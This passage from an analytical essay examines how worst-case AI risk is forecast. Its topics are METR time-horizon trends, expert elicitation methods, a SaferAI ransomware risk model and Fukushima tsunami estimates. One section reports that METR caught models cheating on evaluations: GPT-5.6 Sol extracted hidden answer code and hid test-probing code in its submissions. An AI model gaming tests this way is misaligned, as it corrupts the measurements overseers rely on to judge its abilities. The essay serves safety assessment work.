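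One forecaster's experience suggests that people can also overreact. In mid-January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Three weeks later Opus 4.6 appeared and completed 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. If the 27 hours measured in November are comparable, her first forecast was close and her revised one was far too high. They may not be comparable, because she was guessing about tasks like the old ones and METR used harder ones. Still, when measurements are this noisy, one surprising result is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

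### Running out of long tasks

Only 5 of the 228 tasks METR used to test Mythos Preview would have taken a person 16 hours or more. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Many of the human times are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or longer, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest.

METR had anticipated this limit in its November 2025 report, which considered a hypothetical agent that did as well on every task as the best model had ever done on it. Such an agent would have scored about 10 hours, or about 15 and a half after METR removed tasks that seemed to be broken. The 13 hours 25 minutes were therefore already close to the most that the tests could reliably measure. Similarly, a river gauge that goes underwater in a big flood shows only that the river rose at least that high.

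Near the limit, the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve that analysts fit to the data. METR's formula for the chance that a model succeeds at a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person would need, *h* is the model's time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If a model sometimes fails at very easy tasks, the best fit has a small β, which gives a flat curve. A flat curve crosses the 50 percent line further out, so careless mistakes on easy tasks can make a strong model's horizon look longer. METR (2026) recalculated the result for Opus 4.6 as though it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Leaving out the tasks that were publicly available brought it down to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 14.5 hours had themselves come from a mistake in the fitting that also made the curves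 too flat.

The flat curve matters for threat models as well. Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. On that curve it would have a 40 percent chance of completing a 24-hour task and about a 22 percent chance of completing a 100-hour one. These figures are extrapolations, since METR had no 100-hour tasks, but a 12-hour horizon plainly isn't the length of the longest task a model can do. An attacker who can make many attempts may care more about the 22 percent chance at 100 hours than about the 50 percent chance at 12. But repeated attempts help less than independent trials would, because METR found that on tasks of roughly the length of GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

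### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol result

Models also cheat on tests. In November 2025, METR found 14 runs in which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had cheated. Counting them as successes would have made only a modest difference, raising the model's time horizon from 2.7 hours to 3.8.

By June 2026, the result depended on how cheating was treated. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed what the final tests would check.

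| How METR treats the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | |

None of these figures is clearly right. If a model that cheated could have solved the task honestly, counting the run as a failure underestimates the model's ability, but counting it as a success treats finding a loophole as equivalent to a week's programming. METR didn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement.

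It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion was reasonable and probably correct, but it used the trend to interpret a measurement that should have been a test of the trend. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been a real break from the trend, this reasoning would have made the break harder to notice.

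### What an hour on the scale is worth

A doubling from 3 minutes to 6 looks the same on METR's chart as a doubling from 3 hours to 6. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether the two doublings represent the same gain in ability. METR's curve assumes that a task gets harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time.

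The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Elsewhere it is close to METR's straight line. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves also better predicted results on tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had not used to fit them.

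Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth seen when horizons are plotted against release dates, but their result changes how to interpret it. Leading models crossed the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability could have produced a large gain in horizon, between early 2023 and about the end of 2024. If ability had kept growing at the same rate, horizon growth should have slowed once models passed 30 minutes, but it sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. One reading, the author's and not Nguyen and Fithian's, is that the underlying acceleration was greater than METR's chart suggests.

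*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is less sensitive to such an error because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 moves the whole trend line up without changing its slope.

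At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to about four months of progress. That matters a great deal to a developer who needs six months to prepare safeguards, though it may not matter to someone asking whether AI is improving exponentially.

### Progress at Anthropic and the Mythos jump

A trend can also change because the process behind it changes. AI developers now use their own models to do AI research, so a better model may help them build the next one sooner. If that happens, forecasts extrapolated from earlier years will be too low.

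METR looked for this effect during its eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. It found that progress there on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind the estimate, which come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

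*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. The evidence that the pace has changed is good, but the evidence for how much and why is much weaker, and outsiders cannot see most of it.

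Outsiders are also slow to see the change. Mowshowitz says someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single step and the pace was otherwise normal, but he thinks this argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. An evaluator who fits a trend to released models is therefore using a short, outdated record.

Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Compounding would be hard to detect at first. As a much milder hypothetical example, suppose the time horizon takes 3.6 months to double, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

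| Time from now | Growth at a steady pace | Growth if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 times | 14 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 1,400 times |

METR's confidence intervals are too wide for anyone to tell 10 from 14 after the first year. The difference would be very large by the time it was obvious.

A break can also affect one skill more than the rest. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

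If that skill had been doubling every 3.6 months, seven months of growth would have multiplied it by almost four. This conversion is the author's, and exploitation may not improve at the same pace as general software skills. A single model would have used up the whole margin of a developer who had allowed for six months of growth. METR's horizon estimate for Mythos was too imprecise to show whether its general software ability had also jumped, so a developer watching only that measure could have missed the change.

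### Forecasts under the European code

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice need forecasts of this kind to estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may use forecasts made jointly with other companies, but they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainty. The requirement is useful because others can later compare the estimate with what happened.

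In this hypothetical example, a company's next tier begins at a time horizon of *k* hours and its best model is at *c* hours. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the company will reach the tier in *d* × log₂(*k*/*c*) months. With *k* = 100, *c* = 27 and *d* = 3.6, that is 3.6 × 1.89 ≈ 7 months. With the old doubling time of seven months, it would be about 13 months.

Measurement error widens the range. The company reaches the tier in two and a half months if the model's true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one, and in eleven months if it is smaller by the same factor. The company can report a range of 2 to 13 months instead of a single date, which would hide this uncertainty, but it still has to set a deadline for the safeguards. That deadline should be at the early end of the range, because the company could reach the tier before any later date.

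All of this depends on the company being able to express the tier on a scale with a recorded trend. Time horizons might work for automated research and perhaps for hacking, but they are of little use for predicting when a model will be able to help someone grow a pathogen.

### Reasons to trust the trend

Extrapolation has faults, but it has been more accurate than several well-argued predictions that the trend would break. Greenblatt saw reasonably compelling reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, because developers were greatly expanding *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. He thought horizons might reach eight hours by August. Developers did expand reinforcement learning, but GPT-5's measured horizon was a little over two hours, which was only somewhat faster progress than the old trend.

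Others expected a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast published after METR expanded its tasks, attributed growth of about ten times a year to the same expansion of reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. There was no sign of the slowdown by November 2026, although the predicted period runs through 2027.

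The trend covers seven years and several changes in how developers build models, so it is better evidence than any single theory about what comes next. A cap based on the trend is also better than one based only on today's abilities, because it at least assumes that next year's models will be stronger.

Supporters can add that abilities measured in tests tend to appear later in real work. The November 2026 update gives this some support. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If an AI takeover or fully automated research requires good judgement, the software trend probably overstates how close the danger is.

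This reassurance doesn't apply equally to every threat. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Breaking into a computer is also easy to check, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Hacking therefore seems to be among the skills that improve fastest, and the gap between tests and real use may be smaller for hacking than for other skills.

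### A branch for the break

METR stated its assumption that the trend would not break, but did not include the possibility of a break in its number. A logic tree would have included that possibility. The tree below is the author's illustration, with invented weights, of a forecast somebody might have made in November 2025 for OpenAI's best model in April 2026.

On the first branch, past growth continues. The median horizon is 6 hours, and METR's 13 hours 25 minutes is the 97.5th percentile. On the second, growth is twice as fast. On the third, a breakthrough makes the horizon four times as long as on the first. On a logarithmic scale, all three have the same spread around their medians.

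| Branch | Weight | Median horizon | Chance of exceeding 20 hours | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth continues | 0.85 | 6 hours | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Growth is twice as fast | 0.10 | 13 hours | 16% | 1.6% |
| Sudden fourfold jump | 0.05 | 24 hours | 67% | 3.4% |
| All branches | 1 | | | 5.1% |

Adding the two break branches, which METR had excluded by assumption, raises the chance of passing 20 hours from about 1 in 600 to about 1 in 20, and the 97.5th percentile from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 26 hours. METR's argument that 20 hours was safe would no longer have been enough. METR would also have had to argue either that 26 hours was safe or that OpenAI would notice a break in time to respond.

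The tree would also have shown what to watch for. Growth at twice the old rate should appear gradually in OpenAI's internal results, so METR could have asked to see those every month. A sudden jump might give no warning until the company tested the new model, so the sensible precaution is to test during training and keep the model away from sensitive systems until the results are in. METR did say it hoped to work with developers to catch breaks in the trend early.

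Its weakness is that the result depends heavily on the weights. If the two break branches get 2 percent and 1 percent instead of 10 and 5, the chance of exceeding 20 hours drops to about 1 percent and the 97.5th percentile to about 16 hours, which is back under METR's limit. The time-horizon data contain at most one or two events that anyone would call a break, too few to show which weights were better. OpenAI's results that spring don't show this either, because a forecaster who gave a break a 15 percent chance would also have expected the trend to hold.

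## Can expert judgement make up for missing data?

When planners can't tell from the historical record which branch of a logic tree is right, they use *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for asking specialists for the weight, or probability, of each branch. It is unrelated to the capability elicitation that AI evaluators do. Nuclear engineers learned in the 1980s that the result can depend heavily on whom they ask and how they combine the answers.

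### Two answers for the same nuclear plants

Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, and in the 1980s seismologists had very few recordings of strong shaking there. Two organisations assessed the hazard at the region's nuclear plants anyway. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), questioned experts individually, eleven about where earthquakes occur and five about how hard the ground shakes. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the electricity industry funds, formed six teams of earth scientists who shared a database and met at workshops.

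For a study of severe accidents that the NRC published in 1990, analysts ran both sets of hazard curves through the same models of two plants. The table shows their estimates of how often an earthquake would damage the reactor core.

| Plant | Estimate | With Livermore's hazard | With EPRI's hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania | Mean | 1 in 13,000 years | 1 in 320,000 years |
| Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania | Median | 1 in 230,000 years | 1 in 1.4 million years |
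| Surry, Virginia | Mean | 1 in 8,000 years | 1 in 40,000 years |
| Surry, Virginia | Median | 1 in 67,000 years | 1 in 160,000 years |

Both columns cover the same plants, but at Peach Bottom the means differ by a factor of 25 and the medians by a factor of six.

Some of the gap between the Livermore and EPRI estimates was technical. For example, Livermore counted earthquakes down to magnitude 3.75, while EPRI started at 5. But much of it came from one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts, who expected far stronger shaking than the others. A single high estimate can greatly raise a mean. If four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 1 in 5,000, roughly 20 times what the other four expect.

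- The ordinary mean is about 1 in 4,800.
- The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is about 1 in 40,000.
- The median is 1 in 100,000.

The fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96 percent of the ordinary mean and has no effect on the median. An analyst who chooses between these averages is therefore deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much weight to give a lone dissenter.

Livermore questioned its experts again in the early 1990s, with better-designed questions, and its mean estimates fell much closer to EPRI's. This suggests that the first procedure had exaggerated the disagreement, but it doesn't show that the dissenter was wrong. A seismologist who warned Japan's official committee about a magnitude 9 earthquake before one struck in 2011 would also have been in a minority.

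### The procedure called SSHAC

The NRC, EPRI and the US Department of Energy set up a committee to sort out the disagreement. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee reported in 1997 that the worst problems in such studies were matters of procedure more than of seismology. Engineers call the procedure it recommended SSHAC, after the committee's initials, and the NRC issued more detailed guidance in 2012 and 2018. A large study goes roughly like this:

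1. Specialists present the available data to a small team of evaluators, without arguing for any interpretation.
2. Scientists who favour particular models defend them at a workshop, and others challenge them.
3. The evaluators test the models against the data. They have to set aside their own favourites, including any model they developed themselves.
4. They integrate what they have learned into a logic tree, and give written reasons for each weight.
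5. They calculate a preliminary hazard curve to find out which branches matter most, then revise the tree.
6. A peer-review panel follows the study from the start, and checks both the science and whether the evaluators considered every serious view.

The aim is to represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The centre is the best-supported interpretation, and the range extends to the most extreme ones that someone can defend with evidence. The body is how the weight is spread between the centre and those extremes.

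This differs from a vote. If nine seismologists prefer one model and a tenth shows that another fits the data equally well, the second model should get substantial weight. Livermore's dissenter would have had to defend the estimate of stronger shaking to the other experts, who might have found a mistake or changed their own minds.

In 1997 the committee wanted evaluators to represent the "informed technical community", meaning what all qualified experts would believe if they had studied the same data. Because this community was hypothetical, nobody could check what it thought. The 2012 guidance replaced this standard with defensible interpretations, which reviewers can at least argue about.

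In 2012 the NRC, EPRI and the Department of Energy published a joint model of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States, which replaced the rival models of the 1980s. But experts who spend years in the same workshops may come to agree without being right, and the procedure doesn't test whether their probabilities are accurate.

### Giving more weight to experts who score well

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft in the Netherlands, developed a method that does test them. Alongside the questions that matter, each expert answers perhaps ten *calibration questions*, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5 percent of the time, below the middle one half the time, and below the high one 95 percent of the time. In outline, the expert's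 weight is

*w* = *C* × *I* if *C* ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

*C* measures calibration. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answer should fall in the four intervals below, between and above the expert's three values with probabilities *p* = 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst counts the share *s* of the *N* true answers that fell in each interval and calculates 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*). *C* is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. *I* measures information and is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. The analyst chooses the cutoff α that gives the combined answer the best score.

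Here is an invented example with two experts and ten calibration questions.

| | Answers outside the expert's 90% range | *C* | *I* | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious expert | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 1 | 99.6% |
| Confident expert | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.4% |

The confident expert's narrower ranges don't make up for being wrong so often. If α were 0.05, this expert would get no weight.

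In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies and found that most of the experts were badly calibrated. They then set the weights using some of the calibration questions and tested the combined answers on the rest. On a score that multiplies accuracy by information, Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and calibration on the held-back questions was somewhat worse than with equal weights.

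That is good evidence for the method in ordinary use, but it is less reassuring for setting a worst case, where the main concern is whether the top of the range is high enough. Nobody can check, either, whether an expert who does well on questions about last year's small earthquakes is good at judging a 1-in-10,000-year one.

### What a weight of 0.3 means

Engineers also disagree about what the weights are. Julian Bommer and Frank Scherbaum argued in 2008 that branch weights are ratings of merit, though analysts often treat them as probabilities. The weights can be probabilities only if exactly one branch is true, and nobody thinks that any of the usual formulas for ground shaking is exactly true. Scherbaum and Nicolas Kuehn added in 2011 that scaling ratings to add up to one doesn't make them probabilities.

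Roger Musson of the British Geological Survey replied in 2012 that the weights have to be probabilities because analysts use them to calculate a probability. He suggested reading each weight as the chance that its model is the best of those available, since only one model can be the best, even if none is true.

The results depend on whether the weights are ratings of the models or probabilities of being the best model. Suppose an analyst has two models, A and B, which give yearly rates of 1 in 10,000 and 10 in 10,000, and thinks they are equally good. The mean rate is 5.5 in 10,000. Then someone publishes a slightly revised version of A that gives the same rate. If the weights are ratings, each of the three models now gets a third, and the mean drops to 4 in 10,000 although nobody has learned anything about earthquakes. If the weights are probabilities of being the best, the two versions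 of A split the half that A had before, and the mean stays the same.

Musson's reading is better for this reason. However, the chance that a model is the best available doesn't measure how good the best one is. If every available model leaves out giant earthquakes, the estimated hazard can be far too low even when the weights are sensible.

### 272 experts on the risks of AI

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons, and revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. The experts came from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications.

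The experts considered 24 kinds of risk. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was to occur within five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparably large harm to things such as democracy or privacy.

If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5 percent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective precautions, the average stayed above 10 percent for five risks and above 5 percent for all 24.

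These figures are alarming, but several things make them hard to interpret:

- The threshold mixes very different disasters. A loss of $100 billion is about a tenth of one percent of the world's yearly output, and is much easier to reach than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues had first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.
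- The averages hide disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed sharply about how much probability to put on catastrophe.
- The risks overlap. An AI model that helps to make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating 18 risks of 10 percent as independent would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, but the panel didn't estimate a combined figure and the study doesn't support this one.
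- The panel partly chose itself. Some experts put their own names forward. Of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 20 percent completed the survey. People who spend their careers on a risk may also worry about it more than others do.

The wording of the question also affected the results. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when each expert picked the three risks that concerned them most from the whole list, but twentieth when specialists rated severity.

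Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The study is good evidence that many people who work on AI risk take seriously the possibility of a very costly event within five years, but much weaker evidence that the chance is 21 percent rather than, say, 5 percent.

### One ransomware gang, step by step

A Delphi panel that gives one number for "weapons and cyberattacks" has to think about hundreds of possible attacks at once. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, instead ask experts about small steps they may know something about. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate a yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They first estimate all four without AI, then ask how AI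 would change them.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, a gang of about ten people breaks into a medium-sized company through unpatched software, copies its files, encrypts its computers and demands a ransom.

There are no statistics on how many such gangs exist. The researchers started from about 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware from others, and guessed that 200 were gangs of this size. They then estimated that 40 percent of those target companies of the right size, that 40 percent of those that do both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of the gangs that meet both conditions get in through software flaws. This gives about ten gangs.

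An attack has to succeed at nine steps. The estimated chances of success are 60 percent for getting in, 50 for running malicious code, 70 for gaining administrator privileges, 85 for finding the valuable systems, 65 for spreading to them, 90 for collecting data, 90 for keeping control from outside, 85 for getting the data out, and 80 for the final encryption. Each figure assumes that the previous steps worked, so multiplying them gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds, which is 6.4 percent.

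| Estimate without AI | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | |
| Ransom, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 = 128 successful attacks a year, which would cost about $104 million at $815,000 each. This total is the author's own calculation, and it is probably too low because the ranges extend much further above the most likely values than below them. Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values directly is statistically unsound, since the result doesn't correspond to the mean or any other relevant measure of the total risk. For quantities, they use a distribution whose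 mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. If the ranges in the table were hard limits, the means would be 13.5 gangs and 229 attempts, and substituting just these two means would raise the total to about $160 million.

The researchers therefore use a computer to draw a value for each quantity from its range, multiply the values, and repeat this many times. They take every value in a draw from the same expert, so that one person's optimism about one step can't cancel out another's pessimism about the next.

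To account for AI, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each starting value would change if criminals had a model that could solve a particular hacking challenge, and then did the same for harder challenges. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, discuss them with the group and then revise them. The experts agreed much more on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of gangs. Some gave narrow ranges even when their estimates were far from everyone else's, and one gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, apparently having overlooked it.

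The nine experts could cover only ransomware, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts for the other eight kinds of attack. They compared the AI's estimates with the human ones on ransomware. The AI's probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The humans' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the AI's. The five simulated experts also came from a single model, which makes their estimates much less independent than those of five people.

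As a check, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The check used only one reviewer, but it shows the method's main strength, which is that specialists can dispute a specific estimate like "50 percent for running malicious code" in a way that nobody can dispute a broad one like "21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks". If the true probability of running malicious code were 90 percent instead of 50, the chance of a successful attack would rise from 6.4 to 11.5 percent.

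The method is less useful for worst cases. The researchers acknowledge that it probably underestimates risk when rare, enormous attacks cause much of the damage, and that it can't handle an entirely new kind of attack. They advise against basing decisions on its exact numbers yet. The European code of practice nevertheless requires companies to model risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on what those methods are.

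### Asking insurers about invented disasters

Somebody has to think of a disaster before anyone can estimate its probability. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one team write detailed stories of AI catastrophes that have never happened. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost, and officials would combine the results. The writers and underwriters would work independently and repeat the exercise regularly, so that fewer possible catastrophes go unimagined.

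One model for setting such cases comes from American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner and the morning of the attack. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can look up which downwind buildings it insures.

In the simplest model, disasters happen at random at a constant yearly rate and each causes a random loss. The expected yearly loss is the rate times the average loss. An insurer who relies only on history gives an unprecedented disaster a rate of zero. If underwriters instead judge that a $50 billion disaster has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year, it adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss.

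The Atlanta exercise is a better precedent for estimating the size of a loss than its likelihood, because the government told insurers to assume that the bomb had gone off and didn't ask them how likely that was. For AI disasters, the likelihood is harder to estimate, and underwriters have no claims history to work from.

Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, since more things have to go right for the attackers, but psychologists have found that added detail can make the story seem more probable. Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters should help. Carpenter and colleagues think the exercise could reduce excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because some frightening ideas will look implausible once somebody has to spell out how they would happen. An experiment could test whether this benefit outweighs the tendency of vivid stories to seem more probable than they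 are.

### How experts have done on questions with answers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit, ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts in various fields and 89 *superforecasters*, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. The median expert expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

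When FRI scored the tournament in 2025, it found that the experts had put the probability of a gold medal by that date at 8.6 percent, and the superforecasters at 2.3 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of about 25 percent, and the superforecasters about 10 percent. Both groups had expected slower progress, and averaging more forecasts doesn't correct an error that most of the forecasters share.

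FRI found the same problem in biology. It asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put this at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts thought no model would do this until after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level in April 2025.

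A government that had scheduled its safeguards for 2030 on this advice would have been about five years late. The conditional estimate was more useful because it didn't depend on the date. Once somebody measured the capability, officials had an estimate of the risk it might pose. The experts also thought that screening DNA orders and protecting AI models better would bring the risk back down to about 0.4 percent. Nobody knows whether 1.5 percent is right, and a panel that misjudged AI progress so badly may have misjudged this too. But it makes sense to ask experts what should happen if a model passes a test, and to use test results to determine when that point has been reached.

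Forecasters don't always expect too little. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, thought that time horizons might grow much faster in 2025 than they did.

Cooke's method seems well suited to AI, since new test results arrive every month and could supply calibration questions (the suggestion is the author's). But it would probably not settle the disagreement about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12 percent, and superforecasters put it at about 2 percent. FRI found no relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on these long-term risks, so weighting forecasters by their scores would have done little to narrow the gap.

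### Whether to ask at all

Narayanan and Kapoor, who would rather build resilience than rely on forecasts, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are guesses that look like measurements. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of similar ones, and an engineer can estimate the risk from a new aircraft using well-tested physics. AI catastrophe has neither a *reference class* of similar past events nor an accepted theory.

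Experts also read the same papers, know the same people, and see the same published test results, while the best evidence about unreleased models stays inside the companies. Their errors are therefore likely to be correlated, which makes a large panel less informative than its size suggests. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, a panel of *n* is only as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent experts. If ρ were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, a panel of 272 would be equivalent to about three independent experts. Saeri and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities. That interval reflects the chance involved in who was on the panel, but doesn't allow for mistakes the whole panel shared.

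Supporters of elicitation reply that the decision will depend on someone's judgement anyway. A company that releases a model has decided that the risk is acceptable, and if it asked no one, it relied on the unstated opinion of whoever was in charge. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its research threshold, it relied on a forecast that outsiders could not examine. If it had published separate estimates from several named people, with reasons, readers could at least have seen how much the forecasters disagreed and later checked who was right.

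The case for writing expert judgements down is stronger than the case for averaging them, because an average from 272 experts seems more authoritative than one manager's hunch but may rest on little more evidence. The experts in the biology study were wrong about the date by at least five years, so a regulator who had used their median estimate as a deadline would have done worse than one who tested every new model. A regulator who keeps the individual answers can ask what the most worried expert has seen that the others haven't, and which test would show whether that expert is right.

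## Fukushima: a failure of method or of its use?

A better estimate of the worst case helps only if the people in charge act on it. Fukushima Daiichi is a good test of this because its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated the size of the flood roughly correctly almost three years before it came.

### From 3.1 metres to 15.7

When TEPCO sought permission in 1966 to build the plant, it designed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height measured at a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, TEPCO also cut a coastal bluff down from about 30 metres to 10 before putting up the main buildings, partly to make it easier to pump seawater to the reactors. The seawater pumps stood lower, at about 4 metres.

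The table gives the later estimates, measured from roughly sea level. They come from Synolakis and Kânoğlu, TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report (Interim Report)*, and Omoto (2016), in *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*.

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method, using local historical earthquakes | 5.7 m |
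| Spring 2008 | The government's 2002 forecast | 8.4 to 10.2 m, and up to 15.7 m on the site |
| December 2008 | A draft model of the tsunami of 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 m |
| 2009 | Civil engineers' method, with newer sea-floor and tide data | 6.1 m |
| 11 March 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 m, and 11.5 to 15.5 m around Units 1 to 4 |

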